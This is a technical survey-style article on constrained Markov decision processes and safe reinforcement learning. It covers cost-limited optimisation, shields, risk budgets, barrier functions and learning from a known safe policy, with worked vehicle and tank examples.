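# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning with a known constraint or a known safe policy

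## Why an agent that learns by trial needs prior knowledge to stay safe

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent seeks as much reward as possible while keeping one or more safety costs under set limits. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book on systems with one controller and several competing aims, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CMDP has since become the prevalent model in safe reinforcement learning.

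The agent in such a model is whatever makes the decisions, such as the software that steers a delivery vehicle. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation (the vehicle's position, its speed, the traffic around it), and it picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, which is why the model is called "Markov". The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of a fixed number of steps, H, after which the process restarts.

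A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. It tries actions, records the results, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. Some of the actions it tries will be mistakes, which are harmless in a video game but can be dangerous on a road.

### The model and a two-route example

A CMDP adds a second number to each state and action, the safety cost c(s, a), and keeps it apart from the reward r(s, a). Write V_r(π) for the total reward that policy π earns in an episode on average, and V_c(π) for the total safety cost that it incurs on average. The problem is then

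$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \alpha ,$$

where α is the cost limit. With several kinds of danger there are several safety costs, each with its own limit. Many papers let the episode run forever and give later steps less weight, which changes the formulas slightly and the ideas hardly at all.

Suppose a vehicle chooses between two routes once per episode. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a safety cost of 0.3, the slow route earns 6 at a cost of 0.05, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow route uses only half of it. A policy that takes the fast route with probability p has an expected cost of 0.05 + 0.25p, which reaches 0.1 at p = 0.2. The best policy therefore takes the fast route 20% of the time and earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 on average, more than any policy that always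 takes the same route can earn within the limit.

An engineer could instead drop the limit and subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of safety cost. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that, under fairly general conditions, there is a penalty per unit at which the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, once the penalty times α is added back. In the example that penalty is 16, at which both routes score 5.2 and the agent has no reason to prefer the 20% mixture to any other. With a lower penalty it always takes the fast route, at three times the permitted cost, and with a higher one it always takes the slow route. Finding the value 16 requires knowing the rewards and costs of both routes, whereas the vehicle's operator can set a limit of 0.1 in advance.

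### Solving a CMDP as a linear program

Backward induction is a simple way to solve a Markov decision process that has no cost limit. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. This works because the best actions from any step onward depend only on the agent's state at that step (Bellman's principle of optimality).

A limit on expected cost can break Bellman's principle. Suppose that half of all episodes begin at a second depot, where the only road has no safety cost. The average over all episodes must still be at most 0.1, so vehicles at the first depot may now average 0.2, and the best share of fast trips there rises from 20% to 60%. Nothing about the first depot has changed, but the right choice there now depends on what happens at the second, which the vehicle will not visit in that episode. *On constrained Markov decision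 processes* (1996) reports that when some states cannot be reached from others, the only optimal policy under limits on expected frequencies may violate Bellman's principle, whereas constraints on each single run do not have this drawback.

Altman instead turns the problem into a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are not the policy's probabilities but its occupancy measure, q_h(s, a), the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines it as an expected number of visits, which comes to the same thing, since an agent can make at most one such visit per step. Total reward and total safety cost are both plain sums over q. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation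 in Constrained MDPs*, give the full program for episodes of fixed length. In terms of a reward to maximise and one safety cost, it reads:

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \alpha ,$$

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s) , \qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for } h \ge 2 .$$

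Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and p is the transition probability. The last line requires the probability of being in a state at step h to equal the total probability of entering it from step h − 1. Without those equations, the program could put all its weight on the most rewarding states, whether or not the agent could reach them.

Under the policy given by a solution q, an agent in state s at step h takes action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b. The two-route example has one state and one step, so the only unknowns are q(fast) and q(slow), which add up to 1. The solution is q(fast) = 0.2 and q(slow) = 0.8.

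An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, for problems with discounted rewards and M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single safety constraint, some optimal policy therefore randomizes between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

The method has two limits. First, the program has one unknown for every combination of state, action and step, so 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps give a million unknowns. Second, it needs p, r and c as inputs. Someone who knows all three can compute a safe policy before the vehicle leaves the depot, but a learning agent has to discover them, and it apparently has to drive a road to learn its cost.

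### What different safety constraints permit

The cost of 0.3 on the fast route could be a fixed amount that every trip uses up, such as wear on the brakes, or it could be a probability. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual coding, in which the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. Under that coding, the fast route ends in a crash 30% of the time and the slow route 5% of the time.

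A cost limit of 0.1 then permits one crash in ten episodes on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in ten independent episodes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Over 1,000 episodes the operator should expect about 100 crashes, even though the policy stays within its limit. To hold the chance of any crash in ten episodes to 10%, the limit per episode would have to be about 0.01, which neither route meets.

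*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They divide mainly into constraints on an average and constraints that must hold with probability 1. A high-probability constraint falls between the two, requiring the total cost to stay under a limit with at least a stated probability. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes it among the limits on total cost. The two routes show how much these constraints differ. Each cell gives the best policy that the constraint permits.

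| Constraint, with limit 0.1 | Each trip uses up exactly 0.3 or 0.05 | Each trip crashes with probability 30% or 5%, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost within the limit | Fast route 20% of the time, reward 6.8 | Fast route 20% of the time, reward 6.8 |
| Total cost within the limit with probability at least 90% | Fast route 10% of the time, reward 6.4 | Fast route 20% of the time, reward 6.8 |
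| Total cost within the limit in every episode | Slow route only, reward 6 | No policy qualifies |

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish steady wear from rare disaster. The strict constraint does, but in the crash case it leaves the agent no permitted action unless the agent may also stay at the depot. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give greater safety but lower reward.

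A state-wise constraint must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples where one breach is enough to cause harm: the torque on a robot's joint, the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, the dose of a drug, and the pressure in a reactor. Constraining an average is unsuitable in these cases because staying within the limit at later steps does not undo the harm.

The kinds of constraint are related, though, and designers can often convert one into another. If S_unsafe is the set of unsafe states, then

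$$\Pr(\text{at least one visit to } S_{\text{unsafe}}) \;\le\; \sum_{h} \Pr(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits to } S_{\text{unsafe}}] .$$

Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. A limit on the expected number of unsafe visits therefore also limits the chance of any such visit, but it can be stricter than necessary. For example, if a robot strays into a forbidden zone in 1% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1, while the probability of any unsafe step is only 0.01.

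A second conversion, which Wachi and colleagues build on earlier work, turns a limit on total cost in every episode into a limit at every step. The agent tracks a balance that starts at α and falls by the cost of each action. An action is acceptable only if its cost does not exceed the balance. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within α exactly when the balance never drops below zero. The drawback is that the balance becomes part of the state, so the agent has to learn what to do at each level of the balance.

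### Safety while the agent is still learning

All of this concerns a single policy, but a learning agent runs many, one after another. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that must satisfy the constraint only after learning has converged from those that must also satisfy it during training. Satisfying it only after convergence may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the policies the agent tries during training can crash vehicles too.

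Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways to total constraint violations during training. One sums all deviations from the limit, so overshoots and undershoots cancel, while the stricter one counts only the overshoots. Suppose that a learner drives the slow route in four episodes, falling 0.05 below the limit each time, and the fast route in the fifth, exceeding it by 0.2. The first total is zero and the second is 0.2. A learner that chooses at random before each trip, taking the fast route with probability 0.2, scores zero on both because its expected deviation from the limit is zero in every episode, although over a year it would take each route about as often as the first learner.

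For agents with no knowledge of the transitions, rewards or costs, Efroni and colleagues prove that two of their algorithms keep the stricter sum from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but violations still happen. The design almost guarantees them because both algorithms are optimistic about safety and plan with safety costs at the low end of the range consistent with the data. They can therefore treat an untried action as safe until enough violations have shown that it isn't.

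The stronger standard is called zero violation. It requires that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during learning has an expected safety cost within the limit. This probability is over the data from which the agent learns, not the outcome of any one trip. With a limit of 0.1, a zero-violation algorithm may still wreck about 100 vehicles in 1,000 episodes, but with high probability it never runs a policy whose risk of a wreck on a trip exceeds one in ten.

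### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot be sure of meeting that standard, or even of avoiding ruin. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent cannot leave either one, and it has no information about which action leads where.

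No algorithm succeeds in every world. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, for T steps. In one world the left-hand action leads to Heaven and the right-hand action to Hell, and in a second world the two are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has observed nothing that differs between the worlds, so any algorithm goes left with the same probability p in both. The agent therefore ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the chance of Hell is at least 1/2 and the expected loss is at least T/2.

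That loss is an instance of regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best safe policy. Learning theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. Here regret grows in proportion to T. Faster computers and better exploration cannot help, because the agent must make the irreversible choice before it can observe anything that distinguishes the two worlds.

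Caution alone does not solve the problem either. Suppose a third action keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of one half per step. If the agent knows that this action is harmless, it can stay out of Hell forever, but then it never reaches Heaven and again loses T/2. If it does not know, the third action could lead anywhere, just like the other two. As Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma, the agent cannot risk neglecting an unexplored action, since it might lead to paradise, and cannot risk trying it, since it might lead to disaster.

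Every positive result in the field therefore rests on some assumption that removes the dilemma, and Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into classes. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. The environment may reset at regular intervals, as in the work of Efroni and colleagues, or every state may be reachable from every other. A less obvious version redefines regret to compare the agent with a better policy only from the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then incurs no further regret, because all of its actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues object that such assumptions fail where safety matters most, since a vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. That seems right for physical harm. An agent that trains in a simulator can recover from every error, but the difficulty is then whether the simulator resembles the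 road.

Outside help is the rarest class, and Plaut and colleagues use it themselves. Their agent may ask a mentor what to do when a situation looks unfamiliar.

Prior knowledge, which seems to be used mostly in work on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), can take the form of a known constraint or a known safe policy. With a known constraint, the agent knows from the start which states or actions are unsafe, because someone has already identified them. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this is like having a warning sign on one of the doors. The agent never has to open that door and can explore everything else by trial and error.

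The agent may instead have a known safe policy, a rule of behaviour whose safety cost β is below the limit α. This policy gives no information about untried actions, but the agent can follow it between trials of them. Suppose the slow route is the known safe policy, with β = 0.05, and nothing is known about the fast route. At worst, the vehicle crashes every time it takes the fast route, at a cost of 1. A policy that tries the fast route in 5% of episodes then has an expected cost of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, which is still within the limit of 0.1. The margin d = α − β limits how often the agent can experiment, so the agent learns more slowly when the margin is smaller. This calculation assumes that a new vehicle is available at the depot after each crash. In the Heaven or Hell problem nothing resets, so the same small experiment puts every later step at risk, which is why Plaut and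 colleagues list the known safe policy together with periodic resets.

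## Proofs for a known constraint: ruling out actions in advance

The simplest known constraint is a complete list of the forbidden actions in every state. A program can remove those actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses, a technique called action masking. If the list for the depot forbids the fast route, only the slow route is left, so the agent obeys the constraint from its first trip, before it has learned anything.

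Masking the actions on the list leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions. Its policies are exactly those that obey the list, so the best of them is the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will also find it here, without taking a forbidden action during learning. This holds only if every state the agent can reach has at least one permitted action and the list is exactly right. A missing entry permits a harmful action, and an unnecessary one may rule out the best safe policy.

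When there are many states, nobody can list the safe actions for each one by hand. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that masking in practice requires an efficient function that returns a large enough set of provably safe actions for the agent's current state.

A mask also rules out actions separately in each state, so it suits a state-wise constraint better than a limit on an average. Such a limit would let the vehicle take the fast route on some of its trips.

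### The safe set of a braking car

People usually know which states are unsafe (a crash, an overflowing tank) but have to work out which actions lead to them. Blocking only the actions that would cause harm in the next step isn't enough.

In a simple example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step the driver lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, up to a maximum of 4, and the car then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. Under full braking from speed 4, it moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1, and then stops, so it needs 6 free cells. With only 5, two steps of full braking bring it up to the wall at speed 2, and the third step carries it into the wall even at speed 1. A crash was already unavoidable at the start, but a mask that looks one step ahead would have blocked nothing at that point.

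Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could detect anything abnormal.

What the agent needs is the safe set, the states from which it can avoid every unsafe state indefinitely. A program can compute it backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Start with all states and remove the unsafe ones.
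2. Remove every state that has no action certain to lead to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

If K₀ is the set after step 1, each later pass computes

$$K_{i+1} = \{\, s \in K_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has all its possible next states in } K_i \,\} .$$

With a finite number of states, the procedure must end, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. Each remaining state has an action that always leads to a remaining state, so an agent that starts in the set can stay in it forever. If the procedure removes a state in pass k, an agent that starts there has a nonzero probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, whatever it does.

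For the car, the first pass removes the states from which the car hits the wall at the next step even under full braking. The second pass removes the states from which full braking leads to a state that the first pass removed, and so on.

| Speed | Free cells removed in pass 1 | In pass 2 | In pass 3 | Fewest free cells in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | none | none | none | 0 |
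| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

The third pass removes the state with speed 4 and 5 free cells, which is three steps from the collision. A fourth pass removes nothing. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells, but the program finds this boundary from the rules of motion alone.

### From the safe set to a shield

A shield allows an action only if every state the action could lead to is in the safe set. At speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead, the driver may brake or stay at speed 3. Accelerating to speed 4 would leave 4 free cells where the car needs 6, so the shield blocks it. The driver needs at least 10 free cells ahead to accelerate to speed 4.

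These checks require a model of where each action can lead. The model doesn't have to include rewards or, in this version, probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a coarse model is enough, as long as it includes everything the real environment can do. They call such a model an abstraction, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers do not know exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the learner must discover this. To build the shield, a program sets up a game in which the environment picks any behaviour the model permits and the controller responds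 with an action. The safe set consists of the positions from which the controller can always avoid losing.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and synthesis took less than a second in 2017. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres, which would raise a level of 94 to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

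Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never violates the written constraint as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield could therefore safely allow more actions only if its model were more precise.

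A shield can act before the agent chooses, like a mask, or it can check the agent's proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. Engineers can add the second kind to a finished controller without changing the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning with such a shield still converges, provided that the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the shield chooses replacements by a fixed rule, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. The trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

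*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes how learning can go wrong even with perfect safety information. Suppose a policy proposes a fast route 90% of the time and a slow route 10% of the time, and the shield always replaces the fast route with the slow one. The vehicle then takes the slow route on every trip, but a learner that doesn't account for the replacements updates its policy as if it had chosen that route with a probability of 10%. Because these updates use the wrong probabilities, the learner may never find the best policy.

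### Shields that allow a small risk

Now suppose the car's brakes fail in 1% of the steps in which the driver uses them, leaving its speed unchanged. They could fail many times in a row, so no moving car is certain to stop before the wall. The backward computation therefore removes every state with a speed above zero, so the shield never lets the parked car move. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for classical shields in general, which block any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the chance.

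An agent that may accept some risk needs to know how small the risk can be. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s, under the most careful policy. It is the smallest solution of

$$m(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,} \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A car at speed 4 with 6 free cells stops in time only if the brakes work four times in a row, so its m is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. With 10 free cells, the car can still stop in time after one brake failure, and sometimes after two, so m falls to about 0.06%.

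The usual way to solve the equation is value iteration, which sets m to 1 in the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) warn in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this approaches the true values from below, so stopping early understates the risk. They use newer variants that also give upper bounds.

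Knowing m is still not enough, because small risks add up. Older shields called δ-shields block an action if its least possible risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a fixed factor. In one example from Heck and colleagues, the risk cannot fall below 10%, and the agent meets two optional risky actions in succession. Taking one raises the total risk to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%. Under a limit of 20%, either action is acceptable alone, but both together are not. A δ-shield can still allow both, because it checks the second action without accounting for the first.

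Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall solve this by adding a risk budget to the state. The budget starts at the limit α. With each action, the agent sets a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be lower than the value of m in its state.

These rules keep the agent safe because the first rule prevents the average budget from rising above α. In an unsafe state m equals 1, so the budget must also be 1. The probability of reaching unsafe states therefore can't exceed α, because the average budget would then exceed α too. The guarantee covers every policy that follows the rules, including poor ones at the start of training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy the shield allows comes as close as desired to the best safe policy, given tight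 enough upper bounds on m.

The budget also restores Bellman's principle, which a cost limit undermines. In the earlier two-depot case, the agent can turn a budget of 0.1 into 0.2 for the first depot and 0 for the second, which needs none. The right choice at the first depot then depends only on the local situation and that budget of 0.2. Standard learning algorithms therefore work inside the shield, although the budget enlarges the state, as the running balance on total cost does.

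Heck and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this one. When no risk is acceptable, a shield can be both safe and fully permissive, meaning it never interferes with a safe policy. But for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state environment has no shield that is both.

In a version of their example, each episode begins at one of two depots with equal probability, and each depot has one harmless road and one dangerous road that always ends in a crash. Under a limit of 0.5, a policy may take the dangerous road at one depot but not at both. A shield monitoring a vehicle at the first depot has no information about what the same policy would have done at the second. If the shield blocks the dangerous road at either depot, it interferes with a safe policy that takes the dangerous road only there. If it blocks neither, it allows a policy that always crashes.

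The two results are compatible because the risk budget gives the shield information that Heck and colleagues' shields do not have. The agent has to commit to a division of the risk between the depots before it knows which one it will get.

When an agent supplies only actions, the designer must trade safety against permissiveness. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible on all the paths that did not occur. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.

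They place saturated shields between these two. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. Their program approaches such a shield by adding recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the riskiest policy the shield then allows stays within the limit. It must update the shield only between episodes. If it did so during an episode, it would allow vehicles at both the first and second depots to take the deadly road, because in each case the allowed risk would still be unused.

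### Large and continuous state spaces

All of these computations visit every state of the model. If a drone's position and velocity take six numbers and the designer rounds each to one of 100 values, the model has 10¹² states. At the same resolution, a model of a robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10²⁸ states.

Abstraction helps because the shield needs only the information relevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that used screen images to play the submarine game Seaquest, while the shield read only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. This works when a few quantities determine what is safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) covers a continuous state space with a grid. The method starts from a shield set that the designer must supply, and it adopts an enlargement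 only if the enlargement passes a test on fresh data.

Control engineers often avoid the grid by describing the safe set with a function. Wachi and colleagues relate state-wise constraints to such functions, among them the control barrier function. In its common form this is a function h that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside. Every state x in the set must have an available action u that satisfies

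$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x) ,$$

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all. If every action meets the condition, then h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative, so the system never leaves the set. Engineers call this property forward invariance.

For a car at speed v with a gap x to the wall and a maximum braking rate b, a suitable function is h = x − v²/(2b), the gap minus the stopping distance. The condition then limits the acceleration to at most b(γh/v − 1). With b = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres. At a gap of 60 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A controller can check each acceleration that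 a learned policy outputs and replace any that exceeds the limit with the nearest permitted one.

The theorem assumes that the car starts inside the set, that the equations of motion are correct, and that a permitted action exists at every point of the set. The formula above meets the last requirement because full braking keeps h constant. The simpler choice h = x does not meet it, because h then changes at rate −v whatever the driver does at that moment, so a fast car near the wall may have no permitted action. The theorem also assumes continuous control. A computer that updates the brakes ten times a second can check the condition only at each update, so it needs some extra distance to allow for the time between updates.

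A safety index φ turns the sign around, so that low values are safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use it in discrete time and require of every action that

$$\phi(s') < \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\; 0\} .$$

When φ is above the small constant η, each action must lower it by more than η. Otherwise, each action must leave φ below zero. For collision avoidance, the obvious index, the required distance minus the actual one (x_min − x), has the same flaw as h = x, so Ma and colleagues use φ = σ + x_minⁿ − xⁿ − k·dx/dt, with positive constants σ, n and k. A fast approach makes dx/dt strongly negative, which raises the index while the obstacle is still far away.

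According to a cited proof, the system reaches a safe set and stays there if every possible starting state has an action that meets the condition. The dynamics are also assumed to be deterministic. Ensuring that such an action exists is difficult because the designer must choose constants that exclude every state from which a constraint violation is unavoidable.

Most methods of this kind compute φ(s′) from an explicit model, but the implicit safe set algorithm needs only a simulator that it can query. Ma and colleagues use neither and instead learn from experience how actions change the index. Their guarantee is weaker because it applies only to the policy after learning has converged, not during training.

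Barrier functions and safety indices avoid a computation over all 10²⁸ states, but someone has to find a suitable function. For one car and one wall, the function follows from school physics. For a robot with many joints among moving people, finding it may be as hard as computing the safe set.

### When the model, the sensors or the constraint is wrong

Each of these theorems assumes that the model is correct. If ice halves the car's braking power, the shield still allows speed 4 with 6 free cells, and the car hits the wall even though the shield worked as designed.

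In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield stops blocking actions as soon as the environment does something that the model excludes, which is also when there is evidence that the model is wrong. This happens because the controller only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. Their game therefore counts as won once the environment departs from it, and every action is acceptable from then on. An engineer would presumably want more caution at that point, such as an alarm and a switch to a cautious controller, and would have to add it separately.

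In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the risk budget to transition probabilities that are known only to lie within a range. For each action, they require the budget rule to hold under the worst probabilities in that range. They prove that every policy the resulting robust shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the range. If the safety model keeps enough detail, shielding also loses almost no reward compared with the best policy that is safe throughout the range.

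The ranges come from data. If a test driver brakes 1,000 times without a failure, the standard 95% interval for the failure rate reaches about 0.37%, and the shield must account for that rate. If the model has 1,000 such transitions and all the intervals must contain their true rates simultaneously with 95% confidence, the upper end of each interval rises to about 1%.

No number of tests can prove that a failure is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the set of possible transitions is known or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields met it. With too little data, though, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used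 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so these results illustrate the theorem more than they confirm it.

They also prove an upper bound on the reward that imperfect knowledge costs. Take a finite environment whose total reward lies between −B and B. Let η now be the largest error in the learned transition probabilities, T the longest expected time until a run is either in violation or permanently safe, and d the margin by which some policy stays under the limit even in the worst case. If the program has computed the lowest worst-case risk exactly, the loss is at most

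$$2B \cdot \frac{\eta T}{d + \eta T} .$$

With d = 0.1, T = 100 and η = 0.001, the bound equals B, which is not very informative. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers the bound to about 0.18B, but a tenfold gain in accuracy usually requires about a hundred times as much data.

These experiments collected their data by sampling every action in every state of a simulator, including the dangerous ones, which cannot be done safely on a road. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without a freely adjustable simulator and updates the model, the shield and the policy together while the agent acts. It still assumes that the designer knows all the states and which transitions are possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses learned models that give an uncertainty for each prediction.

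Replacing the model with a learned estimate of risk weakens the guarantee further. *ProSh* (2025) bases its shield on a backup critic, a learned estimate of future safety cost. In deterministic environments, the cost of a shielded policy is provably at most α + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c), where α is the cost limit, Δ is the critic's largest error and γ_c is the discount factor for the safety cost. With α = 0.1, γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.202, about twice the limit.

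In continuous systems, the simplest robust approach is to assume the weakest plausible brakes. If the braking rate is between 4 and 5 m/s², the designer sets b = 4 in the barrier function, which increases the required gap at 20 m/s from 40 to 50 metres. The proof then holds for every braking rate in that range, but not for rates below 4 m/s².

Sensor errors require a similar margin. If the car's sensor overstates the gap by one cell, a reading of 6 means the true gap is 5. At speed 4 a crash is then unavoidable, but the shield treats the state as safe. To allow for this error, the shield must require a reading of at least 7 at that speed. More generally, it must find one action that is safe in every state consistent with the reading. This is easy for the car, because braking is always the safest choice, but harder for a vehicle that should swerve left in one possible state and right in another.

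An error in the written constraint has no comparable remedy. The Seaquest shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. Neither rule mentioned the objects that can destroy the submarine, so an agent could obey both and still lose it. Wider probability ranges and larger sensor reserves would not have helped, because they protect against entering states that someone has marked as unsafe, and nobody had marked the states in which those objects destroy the submarine.

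## Proofs for a known safe policy: learning without exceeding the cost limit

A shield requires someone to mark the unsafe states. An agent with a known safe policy can learn without those marks, as long as it observes the safety cost of each action it takes. For example, an operator with no model of the roads may have years of records showing that the slow route ends in a crash on 5% of trips. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, remark that such a policy is commonly available in real applications, because doing nothing often violates no constraint.

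Getting from the known safe policy to a better one without exceeding the cost limit is difficult when the agent knows nothing about the actions it has not tried.

### Turning a safe policy into local constraints

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the limit on total cost, which applies to a policy as a whole, into one condition per state. Their tool is a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to track the energy that a system steadily loses. Here L(s) is a ceiling on the safety cost that the agent may still expect to incur from state s. It is zero where the episode ends and at most α at the start. In every other state, the known safe policy must satisfy

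$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s') \Big] \;\le\; L(s) .$$

The left-hand side is the expected cost of the next step plus the expected ceiling after it. Any new policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state is also safe, because each step lowers the expected ceiling by at least the expected cost of that step. The ceiling starts at α or less and never drops below zero, so the expected costs of all the steps add up to at most α.

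Each condition involves only one state, so ordinary dynamic programming can be used to search for the best permitted policy. The ceiling resembles the risk budget that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall add to a shield, but the designer fixes the ceiling for each state in advance, so the agent doesn't have to track how much of a budget remains.

Suppose a trip has two legs, and on each leg a slow road costs 0.025 and a fast road costs 0.15. The safe policy always takes the slow road, so it costs β = 0.05, and the limit is again α = 0.1. If the ceiling is the safe policy's own remaining cost, which is 0.05 at the start and 0.025 halfway, the agent can never take the fast road and the margin between β and α goes unused. Adding 0.025 to the ceiling for each remaining leg raises it to 0.1 at the start and 0.05 halfway. The inequality then lets the agent take the fast road up to 20% of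 the time on each leg.

That allowance may be in the wrong place. If the fast road saves an hour on the first leg and nothing on the second, the best policy takes it 40% of the time on the first leg and never on the second. Its total cost is exactly 0.1, but it violates the first condition. Ceilings of 0.1 and 0.025 would permit it, but only someone who already knew where the best policy incurs its cost would choose them.

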